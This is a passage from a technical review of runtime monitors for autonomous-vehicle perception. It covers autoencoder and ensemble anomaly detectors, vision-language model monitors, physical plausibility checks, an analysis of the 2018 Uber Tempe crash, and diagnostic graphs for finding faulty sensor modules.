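F is the cumulative distribution, the share of errors below a given value. In the paper's example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065. The monitor compares the average error over the last few frames with this threshold, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

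The evaluation used 72 simulations with normal conditions, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds and checked whether the monitor raised an alarm before the car crashed or left the track. With ε at 5%, the best autoencoder caught 405 of 526 failures (77%). Its false alarm rate in normal conditions was 4.6%, close to the chosen 5%.

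In the altered conditions, however, the false alarm rate rose to 11.9%. There were 1,027 false alarms and 405 correct ones, so only 28% of alarms preceded a failure. The AUROC was 0.92, which would look excellent if reported alone. Setting ε to 1% cut the false alarm rate in altered conditions to 5.2% but also cut the share of failures caught to 56%. Each prediction took about 3 milliseconds.

SelfOracle's reported lead time of up to six seconds calls for caution. Its performance barely fell when the researchers moved the prediction earlier, which surprised them. The simulator increased the rain, snow or fog gradually, so the images were already abnormal long before the car failed. Stocco and colleagues warn that this design may partly explain the result. A hazard that appears suddenly, such as a horse walking out from behind a hedge, gives no such build-up.

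### What a later test found

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) retested SelfOracle in the same simulator. Tonella and Stocco had helped create SelfOracle, so this was not an independent replication. The team used 265 failures from three sets of recordings: extreme weather and lighting, milder weather, and steering networks deliberately made faulty and run in ordinary sunshine. Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, then the share of alarms that were correct.

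| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Faulty network, sunshine | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% | 12.8 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% | 17.7 ms |

These percentages are averages over predictions made one, two and three seconds ahead. In milder weather, the ensemble of 50 caught every failure one or two seconds ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead.

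SelfOracle did well when the images looked abnormal but poorly when the steering network was at fault. It caught only 41% of faulty networks' failures three seconds in advance. This is expected from its design, because an autoencoder trained on sunny images is unlikely to flag another sunny image.

The ensembles' results are probably optimistic. Grewal and colleagues report each method at the threshold that worked best for it. They also appear to have run newly trained ensembles over existing recordings of the faulty networks. If so, the scores measure how much healthy networks disagreed about those images rather than how uncertain the faulty network was. The timings are for steering networks of about 4.7 megabytes each, and five copies of a production detector would be a much heavier load.

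*EvoEye* (2026) includes a baseline inspired by SelfOracle that reconstructs the messages passed between driving modules, rather than camera images.

### Finding the unknown object in the image

A single score for the whole image does not show where an unfamiliar object, such as a horse, is located. Segmentation networks label every pixel, so a monitor can compute a softmax, energy or distance score for each one and produce a heat map. Public benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan provide road scenes in which annotators have marked the unknown objects. A common measure is FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels that a monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to unknown objects.

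An image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 2.1 million pixels, so an FPR95 of 1% means that roughly 21,000 pixels are falsely flagged in an image that is almost entirely ordinary road. Counting pixels also favours large objects, because a monitor can detect 95% of the anomalous pixels by covering an overturned trailer while missing the loose tyre beside it.

Object detectors are usually trained to treat anything without a label as background, so an unknown object may produce no detection to score. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues that encloses the features of known objects in a set of boxes and flags a detection whose features fall outside them. It performed well on two driving datasets with little extra computation, but methods of this kind can only score objects that the detector has proposed.

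A detector can also score well on a benchmark because of how researchers assembled the data. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained an image anomaly detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones and obtained an AUROC of about 1.0. The clean roads came from Cityscapes, and the damaged ones came from another dataset with different cameras and locations. They concluded that the detector had largely learned to tell the datasets apart. Its heat maps also flagged ordinary lane markings.

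### Vision-language models as monitors

Some dangerous scenes contain only familiar objects, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights or a stop sign printed on a billboard. Researchers call these semantic anomalies because the problem lies in what the objects mean in their setting. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can assess such scenes using general knowledge that a detector lacks.

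In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 vision-language models on real driving images. The simplest method was to ask the model whether the scene was anomalous. Their own method, SAVANT, first has the model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and lighting. The model then judges the scene from the image and these descriptions. They also used SAVANT to help label thousands of images, and fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to give a verdict in one step.

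| Model and method | Anomalies caught | Alarms that were correct | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one question | 70% | 94% | 24.9 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, optimised SAVANT | 90% | 86% | 17.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before fine-tuning | 48% | 55% | 1.74 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 91% | 97% | 0.08 s |

The fine-tuned model can run several times a second and had an overall accuracy of 93.8%. However, all the images came from the same collection, and Gemini drafted the labels for both the training and test images before two people reviewed and corrected them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning patterns specific to that dataset and its labels.

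Anomalies also made up half of the test set, a far higher share than on ordinary roads. The reported accuracy implies that the model flagged about 3% of normal images. If one scene in 1,000 were anomalous and both error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 36 would be correct.

Runwal and colleagues tested another model, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, on short video windows from British hazard perception clips. It took 0.485 seconds per decision on a high-end graphics card and caught 77.3% of the hazards, but it flagged 84 of 180 normal windows, and only 37.8% of its alarms were correct. Compressing the model's weights with a 4-bit format called NF4 reduced the share of hazards caught to 10.6%. The same format had worked about as well as the alternative on still images, so testing the compressed model only on still images could have missed this drop.

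The team's safety goals were to catch at least 90% of hazards and to have at least 80% of alarms be correct. It considers the second goal met because 82.8% of alarms were correct in the still-image test. That result is weak, because 79% of those images were anomalous, so flagging every image would have made 79% of alarms correct. The 82.8% figure also comes from the compressed version, which the researchers rule out for video.

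*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the car's response as well as the scene. A vision-language model is shown a clip with the ending hidden and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. For example, the car should continue past a stop sign on a billboard, so braking there is an error, but it should stop for a pressurised fire hose lying across the lane.

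On 235 computer-generated clips, the method classified 83.0% correctly, compared with 74.5% for a model that judged the video in one step. It caught 85 of 110 wrong responses and raised 15 false alarms on 125 correct ones. A variant with hand-marked decision times caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are generally more dangerous. That variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 650 metres. In this form, the method is useful for reviewing recordings but too slow to stop a car.

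### Unusual, uncertain and wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) says out-of-distribution detection should identify anomalous inputs, uncertain models and unsafe outputs, among other things. These three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

A model can make a high-confidence prediction on an unusual input, as with the horse that scored 0.982. Its prediction can also be uncertain on a familiar input, such as a distant shape at dusk that could be a pedestrian or a post. The training data may contain thousands of similar images, but the blurred pixels fit both answers. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and suitable new data can reduce it.

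A model can also be correct when it is uncertain. If three networks in an ensemble label a figure as a cyclist and two label it as a pedestrian, the monitor may raise an alarm even though the majority is correct. All five might also mistake a picture of a stop sign on a billboard for a real sign. The monitor may miss this error because the networks agree, and the car would brake unnecessarily.

Finally, a network can handle an unusual input correctly, as when a detector finds every car in the first snowfall it encounters. Networks can also fail on familiar inputs. The faulty steering networks left the track in the same sunny conditions they were trained in.

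Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on what it is compared with. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which lies outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside that domain but may appear in only a few training images. A network can also fail to learn a sign that is in its training data, because of the settings its developers chose. A score that compares inputs with the training data is unlikely to flag such a sign.

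### Whether novelty is the right target

Ferreira and colleagues argue that "out-of-distribution data" is ambiguous. Every frame differs from the training data in some way, and nothing in the data determines how large a difference should count. A monitor can therefore perform well against one researcher's definition and still miss most of the model's errors. A score computed only from the scene also cannot distinguish the right response from the wrong one. The billboard scene, for example, is equally unusual whether the car brakes or carries on.

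Novelty scores are useful partly because they don't require examples of failure, which are scarce and dangerous to collect. They can also help detect when a vehicle has left its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues consider this essential, even if the model has not yet made an error, because the manufacturer's safety claims apply only within that domain. In extreme weather, SelfOracle gave a useful warning.

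How strongly a novelty alarm indicates an error depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose 2% of frames are unusual, and the perception model is wrong on 10% of those and on 0.5% of the rest. In 10,000 frames, it makes 20 errors on the 200 unusual frames and 49 on the other 9,800. A perfect novelty detector would catch only 20 of the 69 errors, and 180 of its 200 alarms would come when the model's output was correct. Yet an error is about 14 times as likely on a flagged frame as on an average one. An alarm would rarely justify an emergency stop, but it could justify driving more slowly.

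## Plausibility checks on detected objects

Even in a familiar scene, a detector might place a pedestrian four metres above the pavement. A plausibility check, or sanity check, compares a detected object with physical limits, earlier frames, a map or the raw sensor data. A failed check gives a specific reason, such as an impossible height or speed.

### Size and position limits

Camera geometry links an object's size to its distance. An object of height H at distance d covers h pixels in the image:

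h = f · H / d

If a camera's focal length f is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 85 pixels high at 20 metres. If the detector reports a pedestrian at 20 metres in a box 170 pixels high, the pedestrian would have to be 3.4 metres tall, so either the distance or the class is probably wrong.

Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, applied limits to objects from roadside radars and lidars that support automated vehicles. They allowed a length of 25 metres, a width and height of 5 metres, a position 3 metres above the road and a speed of 80 m/s. An object that exceeds a limit loses plausibility gradually:

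p = exp(−Σ excess / limit)

A 30-metre vehicle exceeds the length limit by 5 metres and gets a value of e^(−0.2), or 0.82. The method divides each sensor's evidence among three possibilities: the object exists, it does not exist, or its existence is unknown. Excessive size counts as evidence that the object does not exist. A new detection behind another object counts as "unknown" because the sensor should not have been able to see it.

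Fixed limits have to be loose enough to admit every ordinary road user. With a speed limit of 80 m/s (288 km/h), a parked car wrongly reported as moving at 100 km/h passes the check. Separate limits for each class would be tighter, but they rely on the class label, which may be wrong. Geissler and colleagues therefore added a rule based on size. An object less than 2 metres in both length and width is implausible if it moves faster than 20 m/s (72 km/h). This rule flags a pedestrian reported at motorway speed, whatever the label, but it also flags a small scooter at 75 km/h or a fast car with only one corner visible. The team expected such partial views to be brief.

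The team tested the method in simulation, on a stretch of highway and at an intersection, by comparing averages over five-second intervals. The method could detect a radar misaligned by a few degrees. The experiments do not show what share of individual wrong objects the limits catch, which matters more for a car that must act on a single frame.

### Speed and acceleration limits

Two successive speeds give an object's acceleration, which has much narrower physical limits than speed. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that flags accelerations or decelerations above 7 m/s² and turns faster than 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, after allowing for measurement error. The monitor also uses the reported motion to predict the object's next position and flags a large difference between the predicted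 and reported positions.

For a speed error that appears suddenly, the smallest change that the acceleration limit can detect is

Δv = a · δt + √2 · σ

where a is the acceleration limit, δt the time between frames and σ the uncertainty in each speed. With 7 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 1 m/s, the result is 2.1 m/s. In the team's simulations, the monitor did detect sudden errors above about 2 m/s efficiently.

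A constant speed error is harder to find. If the detector reports a car at 15 m/s in every frame when its true speed is 10 m/s, the reported acceleration is zero, so the error shows only in the positions. The car moves 1 metre in 0.1 seconds instead of the expected 1.5 metres, and position noise can hide that half-metre difference. Comparing positions one second apart would expose a 5-metre difference, but the alarm would come later.

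Buerkle and colleagues' monitor reliably detected constant speed errors only when the errors exceeded 6 m/s. They consider an error of about 3 m/s potentially critical, because that is the typical difference in speed between a standing and a moving pedestrian. They acknowledge that their monitor does not meet this target for constant errors.

### Continuity and the tracking gate

Most trackers already contain a continuity check called the tracking gate. Before each frame, the tracker predicts where an object should be. It then scores how far a new detection lies from that prediction:

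D² = (Δx / σ_x)² + (Δy / σ_y)²

Δx and Δy are the differences along two axes, and σ_x and σ_y are their expected standard deviations, which combine prediction uncertainty and detection noise. The score is the Mahalanobis distance again, applied to positions instead of hidden features. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, 99% of correct detections score below 9.21.

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3 metres. A detection that jumps 1.2 metres along one axis scores (1.2/0.3)² = 16, so the gate rejects it. A detection that is 0.6 metres off along one axis and 0.3 metres off along the other scores 4 + 1 = 5 and passes. At this limit the gate also rejects 1% of correct detections, or three per second for a car tracking 30 objects at ten frames a second. A monitor should therefore wait for repeated rejections of the same object before raising an alarm.

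The gate widens when the detector loses an object, because the prediction becomes less certain. If the standard deviation grows to 0.6 metres after several missed frames, the 1.2-metre jump scores only 4 and passes. The wider gate helps the tracker find the object again, but also makes it easier to attach a detection of something else to the track.

A steady bias passes the gate. Suppose a detector reports every object 1 metre too far away, and a car comes 1 metre closer in each frame. Its true distances are 20, 19 and 18 metres, and the detector reports 21, 20 and 19. The tracker has received only biased values, so it predicts 19 metres for the third frame and the detection scores zero. If the bias appeared suddenly, the first biased detection would score 11.1 and fail, but the tracker might then start a new track at the wrong distance and accept the biased detections that follow.

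The gate cannot test an object that the detector never finds, because that object has no track. If the detector finds a pedestrian for several frames and then loses her, a monitor can use her existing track to flag the missing detections.

Buerkle and colleagues tested their motion monitor by inserting errors into a simulator's list of true objects, and it had the same strengths and weaknesses. In one test with occasional position errors, it caught over 95% of those larger than 0.4 metres. It caught fewer when the errors became more frequent, because several wrong positions in a row start to resemble a constant offset, which it did not detect at all. Its false alarm rate stayed below 0.5% in the pedestrian scenario, even with added position noise.

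An object's presence and class should also stay consistent between frames. Engineers call it "flicker" when an object disappears and returns within a few frames. A pedestrian walking behind a lamp post also disappears briefly, so a flicker check has to account for whether something could have blocked the view. Class changes are simpler to interpret because a vehicle does not turn into a bicycle, although a person pushing a bicycle may look like either a cyclist or a pedestrian.

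### Agreement with the map

A stored map can show that an ordinary-looking object is in an unlikely place. For example, a radar signal that bounces off a guardrail can create a ghost car on the far side of the barrier. Geissler and colleagues lower an object's plausibility with its distance D from the nearest mapped road, using a typical lane width of 3.5 metres:

p = exp(−D / 3.5)

The same formula gives a plausibility score of 0.14 to a car 7 metres from the road and 0.37 to a pedestrian 3.5 metres away, unless the map includes the pavement as part of the road. A vehicle would need different rules for pedestrians because they often stand beside roads and sometimes step into them.

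The check also depends on an accurate estimate of the car's own position and heading. A heading error of 2 degrees displaces an object 100 metres away by 3.5 metres, enough to make a detected car appear to be in the next lane. Many objects would then disagree with the map at once, which helps engineers work out which module is at fault. Roadworks can produce a similar pattern, because traffic uses lanes that are not on the map.

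### Support in raw lidar points

A false object can have a normal size, move smoothly and stay in its lane. Lidar can help reveal it, because a solid object at the reported position should return points. The number of points falls quickly with distance. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, a pedestrian returns about 14 points at 50 metres but only three or four at 100 metres.

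Buerkle and colleagues' monitor sorts the lidar points into an occupancy grid, which divides the area around the car into square cells and gives each cell a probability of containing an obstacle. The software leaves out the road surface and anything the car can pass under. It then makes two comparisons:

- If no cell inside an object's outline has a probability of at least 0.8, the object is probably false.
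- If a cell outside every listed object has a probability above 0.8, the detector may have missed something.

The second comparison can reveal an object that was never tracked, but the 2021 experiments measured only position and speed errors, and the team refers to its earlier work for missed objects. An occupied cell might also contain a hedge or a wall, so the comparison works only if the perception system lists such obstacles too.

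The grid can also find the steady bias that passes the tracking gate, because the lidar points stay where the object really is. The smallest displacement it is certain to detect depends on the cell width c and a safety margin δ:

Δx = √2 · (c + δ) + allowance for uncertainty in the object's outline

With cells of 0.5 metres and a margin of 0.1 metres, the first term is 0.85 metres. This is the worst case, and most errors cross a cell boundary sooner. In the simulations, the grid reliably detected displacements of about 0.7 metres with these cells and 0.4 metres with cells of 0.2 metres. These figures apply to objects reported too far away. A box placed too close to the car may still overlap the real object's edge and pass the check, though that error usually makes the car more cautious.

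On real lidar data from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the grid check caught about 90% of large displacements, and the team attributes the misses to objects that were partly or fully hidden. Although the lidar data was real, the researchers inserted the errors into a list of correct objects. A real detector's errors could be harder for the grid check to catch, because they may involve distant or dark objects that return few lidar points. On a low-power processor that the team considers suitable for safety-certified software, the grid check took only about 18 milliseconds and the motion check about 13.

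### Comparing the shape of a car with its returns

A lidar point inside a box shows that something is there, but it may not be the object the system detected. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) compares the points with the shape of a car. Its monitor checks the output of MonoRUn, a network that estimates three-dimensional boxes from a single camera image. "Energy" here means the mismatch between a box and the evidence, not the energy score computed from a classifier's logits.

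The monitor starts with tests that need little computation. It rejects boxes that have an implausible size, too few lidar points, or no matching outline from Mask R-CNN, a separate network that traces objects in the image. It then fits a ground plane to the scene and squares the gap between the plane and the bottom of the box. With a limit of 0.5 on the squared gap, a car floating more than about 0.7 metres above the road fails. Another term measures whether the box is level with the ground.

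For the remaining boxes, the software adjusts a three-dimensional car shape to fit the lidar points and the outline as closely as possible. A second round of fitting gives more weight to keeping the car on the ground. If the shape then no longer matches the points, the object may belong to another class. In one example, the poor fit revealed that the network had labelled a lorry as a car.

The researchers report fewer false car detections on the KITTI driving dataset but show the improvement only in charts. They chose the rejection threshold using artificial data in which random shifts made half the boxes wrong, whereas the mistakes of real detectors are less random. Lidar noise and motion artefacts also caused the monitor to reject some real cars. The fitting took an average of 680 milliseconds per sample on a desktop processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres. A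 graphics card could shorten this considerably, because most of the time is spent comparing shapes with points.

### Expected and observed radar returns

Radar allows a similar comparison that also uses the strength of the returns. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, test a car's heading, the direction in which its box points. A heading error of 5 degrees shifts the car's predicted position 1.7 metres to one side after 20 metres of travel.

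The software takes the box's position, size and heading from a neural network and calculates what the radar should receive from such a car. It works out which sides face the sensor, how strongly they reflect at that angle and how many detections each part should produce. The wheels need separate treatment because different parts of a rolling tyre move at different speeds, from zero to twice the speed of the car, which spreads out their radar signal.

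The software then measures the difference between the expected and observed returns with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how much has to move and how far. It calculates this distance for the position, number and strength of the returns, then scales the three results and adds them. It repeats the process for 21 headings spanning 10 degrees either side of the network's estimate, and chooses the heading with the lowest total.

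On 1,192 radar frames, this correction reduced the share of headings with errors of at least 5 degrees from 23.7% to 15.9%. The standard deviation of the error fell from 5.27 to 4.24 degrees. The test used a single car in an indoor facility, with a stationary radar and a maximum range of 25 metres.

The correction can also make a good heading worse. When the researchers gave it the true headings from another set of recordings, it still turned the boxes by an average of 3.35 degrees, nearly as much as the network's average error of 3.50 degrees on the test frames. Engert and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, because their system corrects headings instead of raising alarms. Its score compares the 21 headings only with one another in each frame, so a false box could still receive a "best" heading, and a low score does not prove that a car is there.

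### Writing the checks as rules

Engineers can write many of these checks as model assertions, which are short functions that examine a model's recent inputs and outputs. An assertion returns zero if they look acceptable and a positive number if they look wrong. During a drive, a positive result can trigger an alarm. Afterwards, developers can pick training examples from the flagged frames.

Temporal logic gives such rules an exact meaning over time. It adds operators such as G, for "always", and F, for "eventually", to ordinary logical terms. This rule limits how quickly the class of an object x may change:

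G ( change(x) → ¬F(0, 1 s] change(x) )

After the class of object x changes, it must not change again within the next second. If the class changes at 2.0 seconds and again at 2.4 seconds, the monitor can report a violation at 2.4 seconds. The monitor only has to remember the time of the latest change. Engineers would have to test their choice of a one-second limit on ordinary driving, where harmless objects also change class.

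The number of objects on a road varies from frame to frame, which makes such rules awkward to write in older temporal logics. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor et al., 2026) cites Spatio-temporal Perception Logic as a recent extension that can refer to all listed objects and to their positions in two or three dimensions. Such a rule still cannot test an object missing from the list unless it also refers to other evidence.

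Kapoor and colleagues propose writing the rules over embeddings instead of listed objects. Engineers choose reference images of a condition, and a pretrained network converts them into embeddings. The condition counts as true when the embedding of the current image lies within a set distance of a reference. In one example, a robot's gripper must stay empty, and the distance limit is 0.409. Three successive images are 0.327, 0.374 and 0.403 from the nearest reference. The rule fails at the fourth, which is at 0.427, when the gripper has grasped the object.

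This approach might suit an end-to-end driving system that produces no object list, but the team did not test it on road vehicles. In a simulation of a car-like robot, it matched the true conditions closely. A more cautious limit raised the share of goal events detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. On real recordings of robot arms, it agreed with the labels 94% of the time on average, compared with 57% for a vision-language model, and identified the right order of actions in four of five recordings. The method works only if the network gives different embeddings to the situations that matter. Engineers also can't easily tell which part of an image made a condition true.

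### The Tempe crash

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg gives a more precise sequence of classifications than the agency's preliminary findings. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds the classification at 1.2 seconds before impact.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
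| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

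Each time the software changed the pedestrian's class, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an object in the "other" class as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. When she kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough for the software to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic. None of these predictions had her crossing the road on foot. The system design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB findings that WNYC quotes.

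Uber's software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. The software then held back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, or waited for the operator to take over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could brake at maximum force only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow gradually, as the NTSB explains.

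The class-change rule could have flagged the problem much earlier. The system changed her class 4.2 seconds before impact and apparently again at about 3.8 seconds, which would have broken the one-second rule when the car was roughly 74 metres away. Later changes would have broken it by 2.7 seconds at the latest, when the car was about 52 metres away. A stop from 45 mph takes about 52 metres, given half a second's delay and Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the car could brake. The car could therefore have stopped with about 22 metres to spare after the earlier alarm, but with no margin after the later one.

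An ordinary tracking gate might not have helped, because a person walking steadily makes no sudden jump. Comparing the pedestrian's position with a prediction made one second earlier would have been more useful. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, the software expected her to stay still, but at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s she would have moved 1.4 metres. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, that gives a squared normalised error of about 22. A map check could have made matters worse by treating a pedestrian away from a crossing as implausible.

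This reconstruction shows only that the recorded data contained warning signs. The NTSB's account does not cover how often the software reclassified harmless objects, so the rule might have raised many false alarms. The vehicle would also have needed a way to respond to the alarm, such as slowing down and predicting the object's path from its measured positions, whatever its class.

Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, Fortune (2019) reported. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision of its operators among the factors that contributed to the crash, so a better perception monitor would have addressed only part of the problem.

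### When an implausible object is real

Checks based on normal behavior can reject real objects in dangerous situations. For example, a car that hits a barrier at 15 m/s and stops within 0.1 seconds decelerates at 150 m/s². A strict acceleration check would flag this track as false just as the wreck becomes an obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues found that methods that build domain knowledge into a network seem to produce more false positives than more general ones. The separate checks described here use similar knowledge and may share this weakness.

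Deleting every implausible object is a poor response. If hiding a real obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking for a false one, deletion makes sense only when more than 99% of the rejected objects are false. Geissler and colleagues use a more cautious rule for small, fast objects, which moves the evidence from "exists" to "cannot tell". They calculate the probability that an object exists by adding half of the "cannot tell" share to the "exists" share. If the shares were 0.90 for "exists" and 0.05 each for "does not exist" and "cannot tell", the rule would lower the probability from 0.925 to 0.475 and keep the object as a possible obstacle. The planner must still respond to it, which Uber's software failed to do with objects it classed as "other".

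| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss | Real object it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | A pedestrian 3.4 metres tall | A false object of ordinary size | A lorry carrying a 60-metre turbine blade |
| Speed and acceleration | A sudden false change of speed | A small constant speed error | A car hitting a barrier |
| Tracking gate | A sudden jump in position | A steady bias, or an object never detected | A cyclist thrown sideways in a collision |
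| Class changes | A label that keeps alternating | The same wrong label in every frame | A person pushing a bicycle |
| Map | A ghost car behind a guardrail | A ghost car in a normal lane | A car in a temporary lane |
| Lidar points | A box with no points, or points with no box | An error in fog or behind another object | A dark, distant pedestrian |
| Car shape and ground | A lorry labelled as a car | A false object shaped like a car | A car on the upper deck of a transporter |

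## Comparing modules to find which one is wrong

If the lidar detector reports a pedestrian in the lane and the camera detector reports none, at least one of them is wrong, even though each output looks plausible by itself. Fault detection is noticing the disagreement, and fault identification is working out which module or output is wrong.

When the lidar detector reports a pedestrian and the camera detector does not, the right response depends on which detector is wrong. If the camera detector has missed a real pedestrian, the car should brake, but if the lidar detector has reported one who isn't there, braking is unnecessary. Knowing which module was wrong also helps engineers decide which one to improve and helps investigators reconstruct a crash.

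### Building a diagnostic graph

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, describe a method that covers a whole perception system. It uses only the modules' outputs, so it works for neural networks and conventional filters alike. Engineers build a "diagnostic graph" in four steps:

1. They list the modules and what each one produces. A camera detector, for example, produces a list of obstacles.
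2. They list the ways in which each module or output can fail. The camera's network might receive an out-of-distribution input, and its list might then omit a pedestrian. Each of these failure modes is a variable that equals 1 while the failure is happening and 0 otherwise.
3. They add tests, most of which compare two outputs and either pass or fail. Each test has a scope, which is the set of failure modes that it checks. An existing monitor, such as an uncertainty score with a threshold, can serve as a test with one failure mode in its scope.
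4. They add what they already know about how failures spread, such as the rule that a wrong output implies a failure in the module that produced it.

While the car drives, software runs the tests and collects the results into a pattern called a syndrome. It then infers which failure modes best explain that pattern. The approach comes from 1960s research on computers whose processors checked one another's results.

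### Three detectors compared in pairs

Suppose a pedestrian is standing where the camera, lidar and radar can all see her. Three tests compare the detectors' object lists in pairs, and a test fails if its two lists differ. The simplest form of inference is to find the smallest set of faults that explains the results.

| What has happened | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Smallest explanation |
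|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three list the pedestrian | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |
| The camera misses her | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera |
| The radar adds a ghost | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar |
| The camera and lidar both miss her | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar (wrong) |
| All three miss her | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault (wrong) |

If the camera alone misses the pedestrian, both tests involving the camera fail. A single camera fault explains this, while any other explanation needs at least two faults.

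If the camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian that the radar detects, their lists agree, and both tests involving the radar fail. A radar ghost produces the same pattern, so the software identifies the radar as faulty even though it is the only detector that is right. A planner that then ignored the radar would lose its only record of the pedestrian.

The pattern is different when two detectors have faults that do not match. If the camera misses the pedestrian and the lidar adds a ghost, the camera's list contains zero objects, the lidar's contains two and the third detector's contains one, so every test fails. At least two detectors must be wrong, but the tests cannot show which ones.

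### How many faults the tests can locate

A system is κ-diagnosable if its test results, together called the syndrome, always identify every fault correctly when at most κ faults are present. Two different sets of up to κ faults can therefore never produce the same syndrome.

Take N outputs with one failure mode each, compared in pairs. Assume that a test always fails when exactly one of its two outputs is wrong, always passes when both are right, and may do either when both are wrong. The system is then κ-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

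- N is at least 2κ + 1.
- Every output takes part in at least κ tests.
- For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q outputs shares tests with more than q outputs outside the group.

Requiring 2κ + 1 outputs ensures that the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones. The condition on groups rules out test layouts in which some outputs have too few links to the rest.

Three detectors compared in pairs meet these conditions for κ = 1. Locating any two faults takes at least five outputs, which is a lot of redundancy for a car. Even then, the guarantee would not help if fog made three of the five detectors fail together.

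Comparing outputs over time can add some redundancy. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes an earlier monitor, PerSyS. Its graph for object detection had four outputs and could locate one fault. Adding the outputs from the previous moment, with tests between the two moments, let it locate two. But the larger graph treats each moment's output separately, so a camera that misses the same pedestrian at both moments counts as two faults. The extra tests are therefore most useful for brief errors.

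### Deterministic, probabilistic and learned inference

The deterministic version of the 2023 method treats the search for the smallest explanation as an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ fᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢ ≥ 1 over the scope of every failed test

Here fᵢ is 1 if failure mode i is active. Further constraints express rules such as the link between a wrong output and its module. This version needs no training data, but it assumes a failed test is never a false alarm. The tested form also does not use any test that passes.

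The probabilistic version allows for unreliable tests. It gives each failure mode in a test's scope a probability dᵢ of making the test fail when active, and a probability aᵢ of causing a false alarm when inactive:

P(pass) = Π (1 − dᵢ)^(fᵢ) · (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ)

The software multiplies these probabilities together across all tests, along with the prior probability of each failure, and looks for the most probable combination of failures. This structure is a factor graph, and the researchers learned its parameters from labelled examples.

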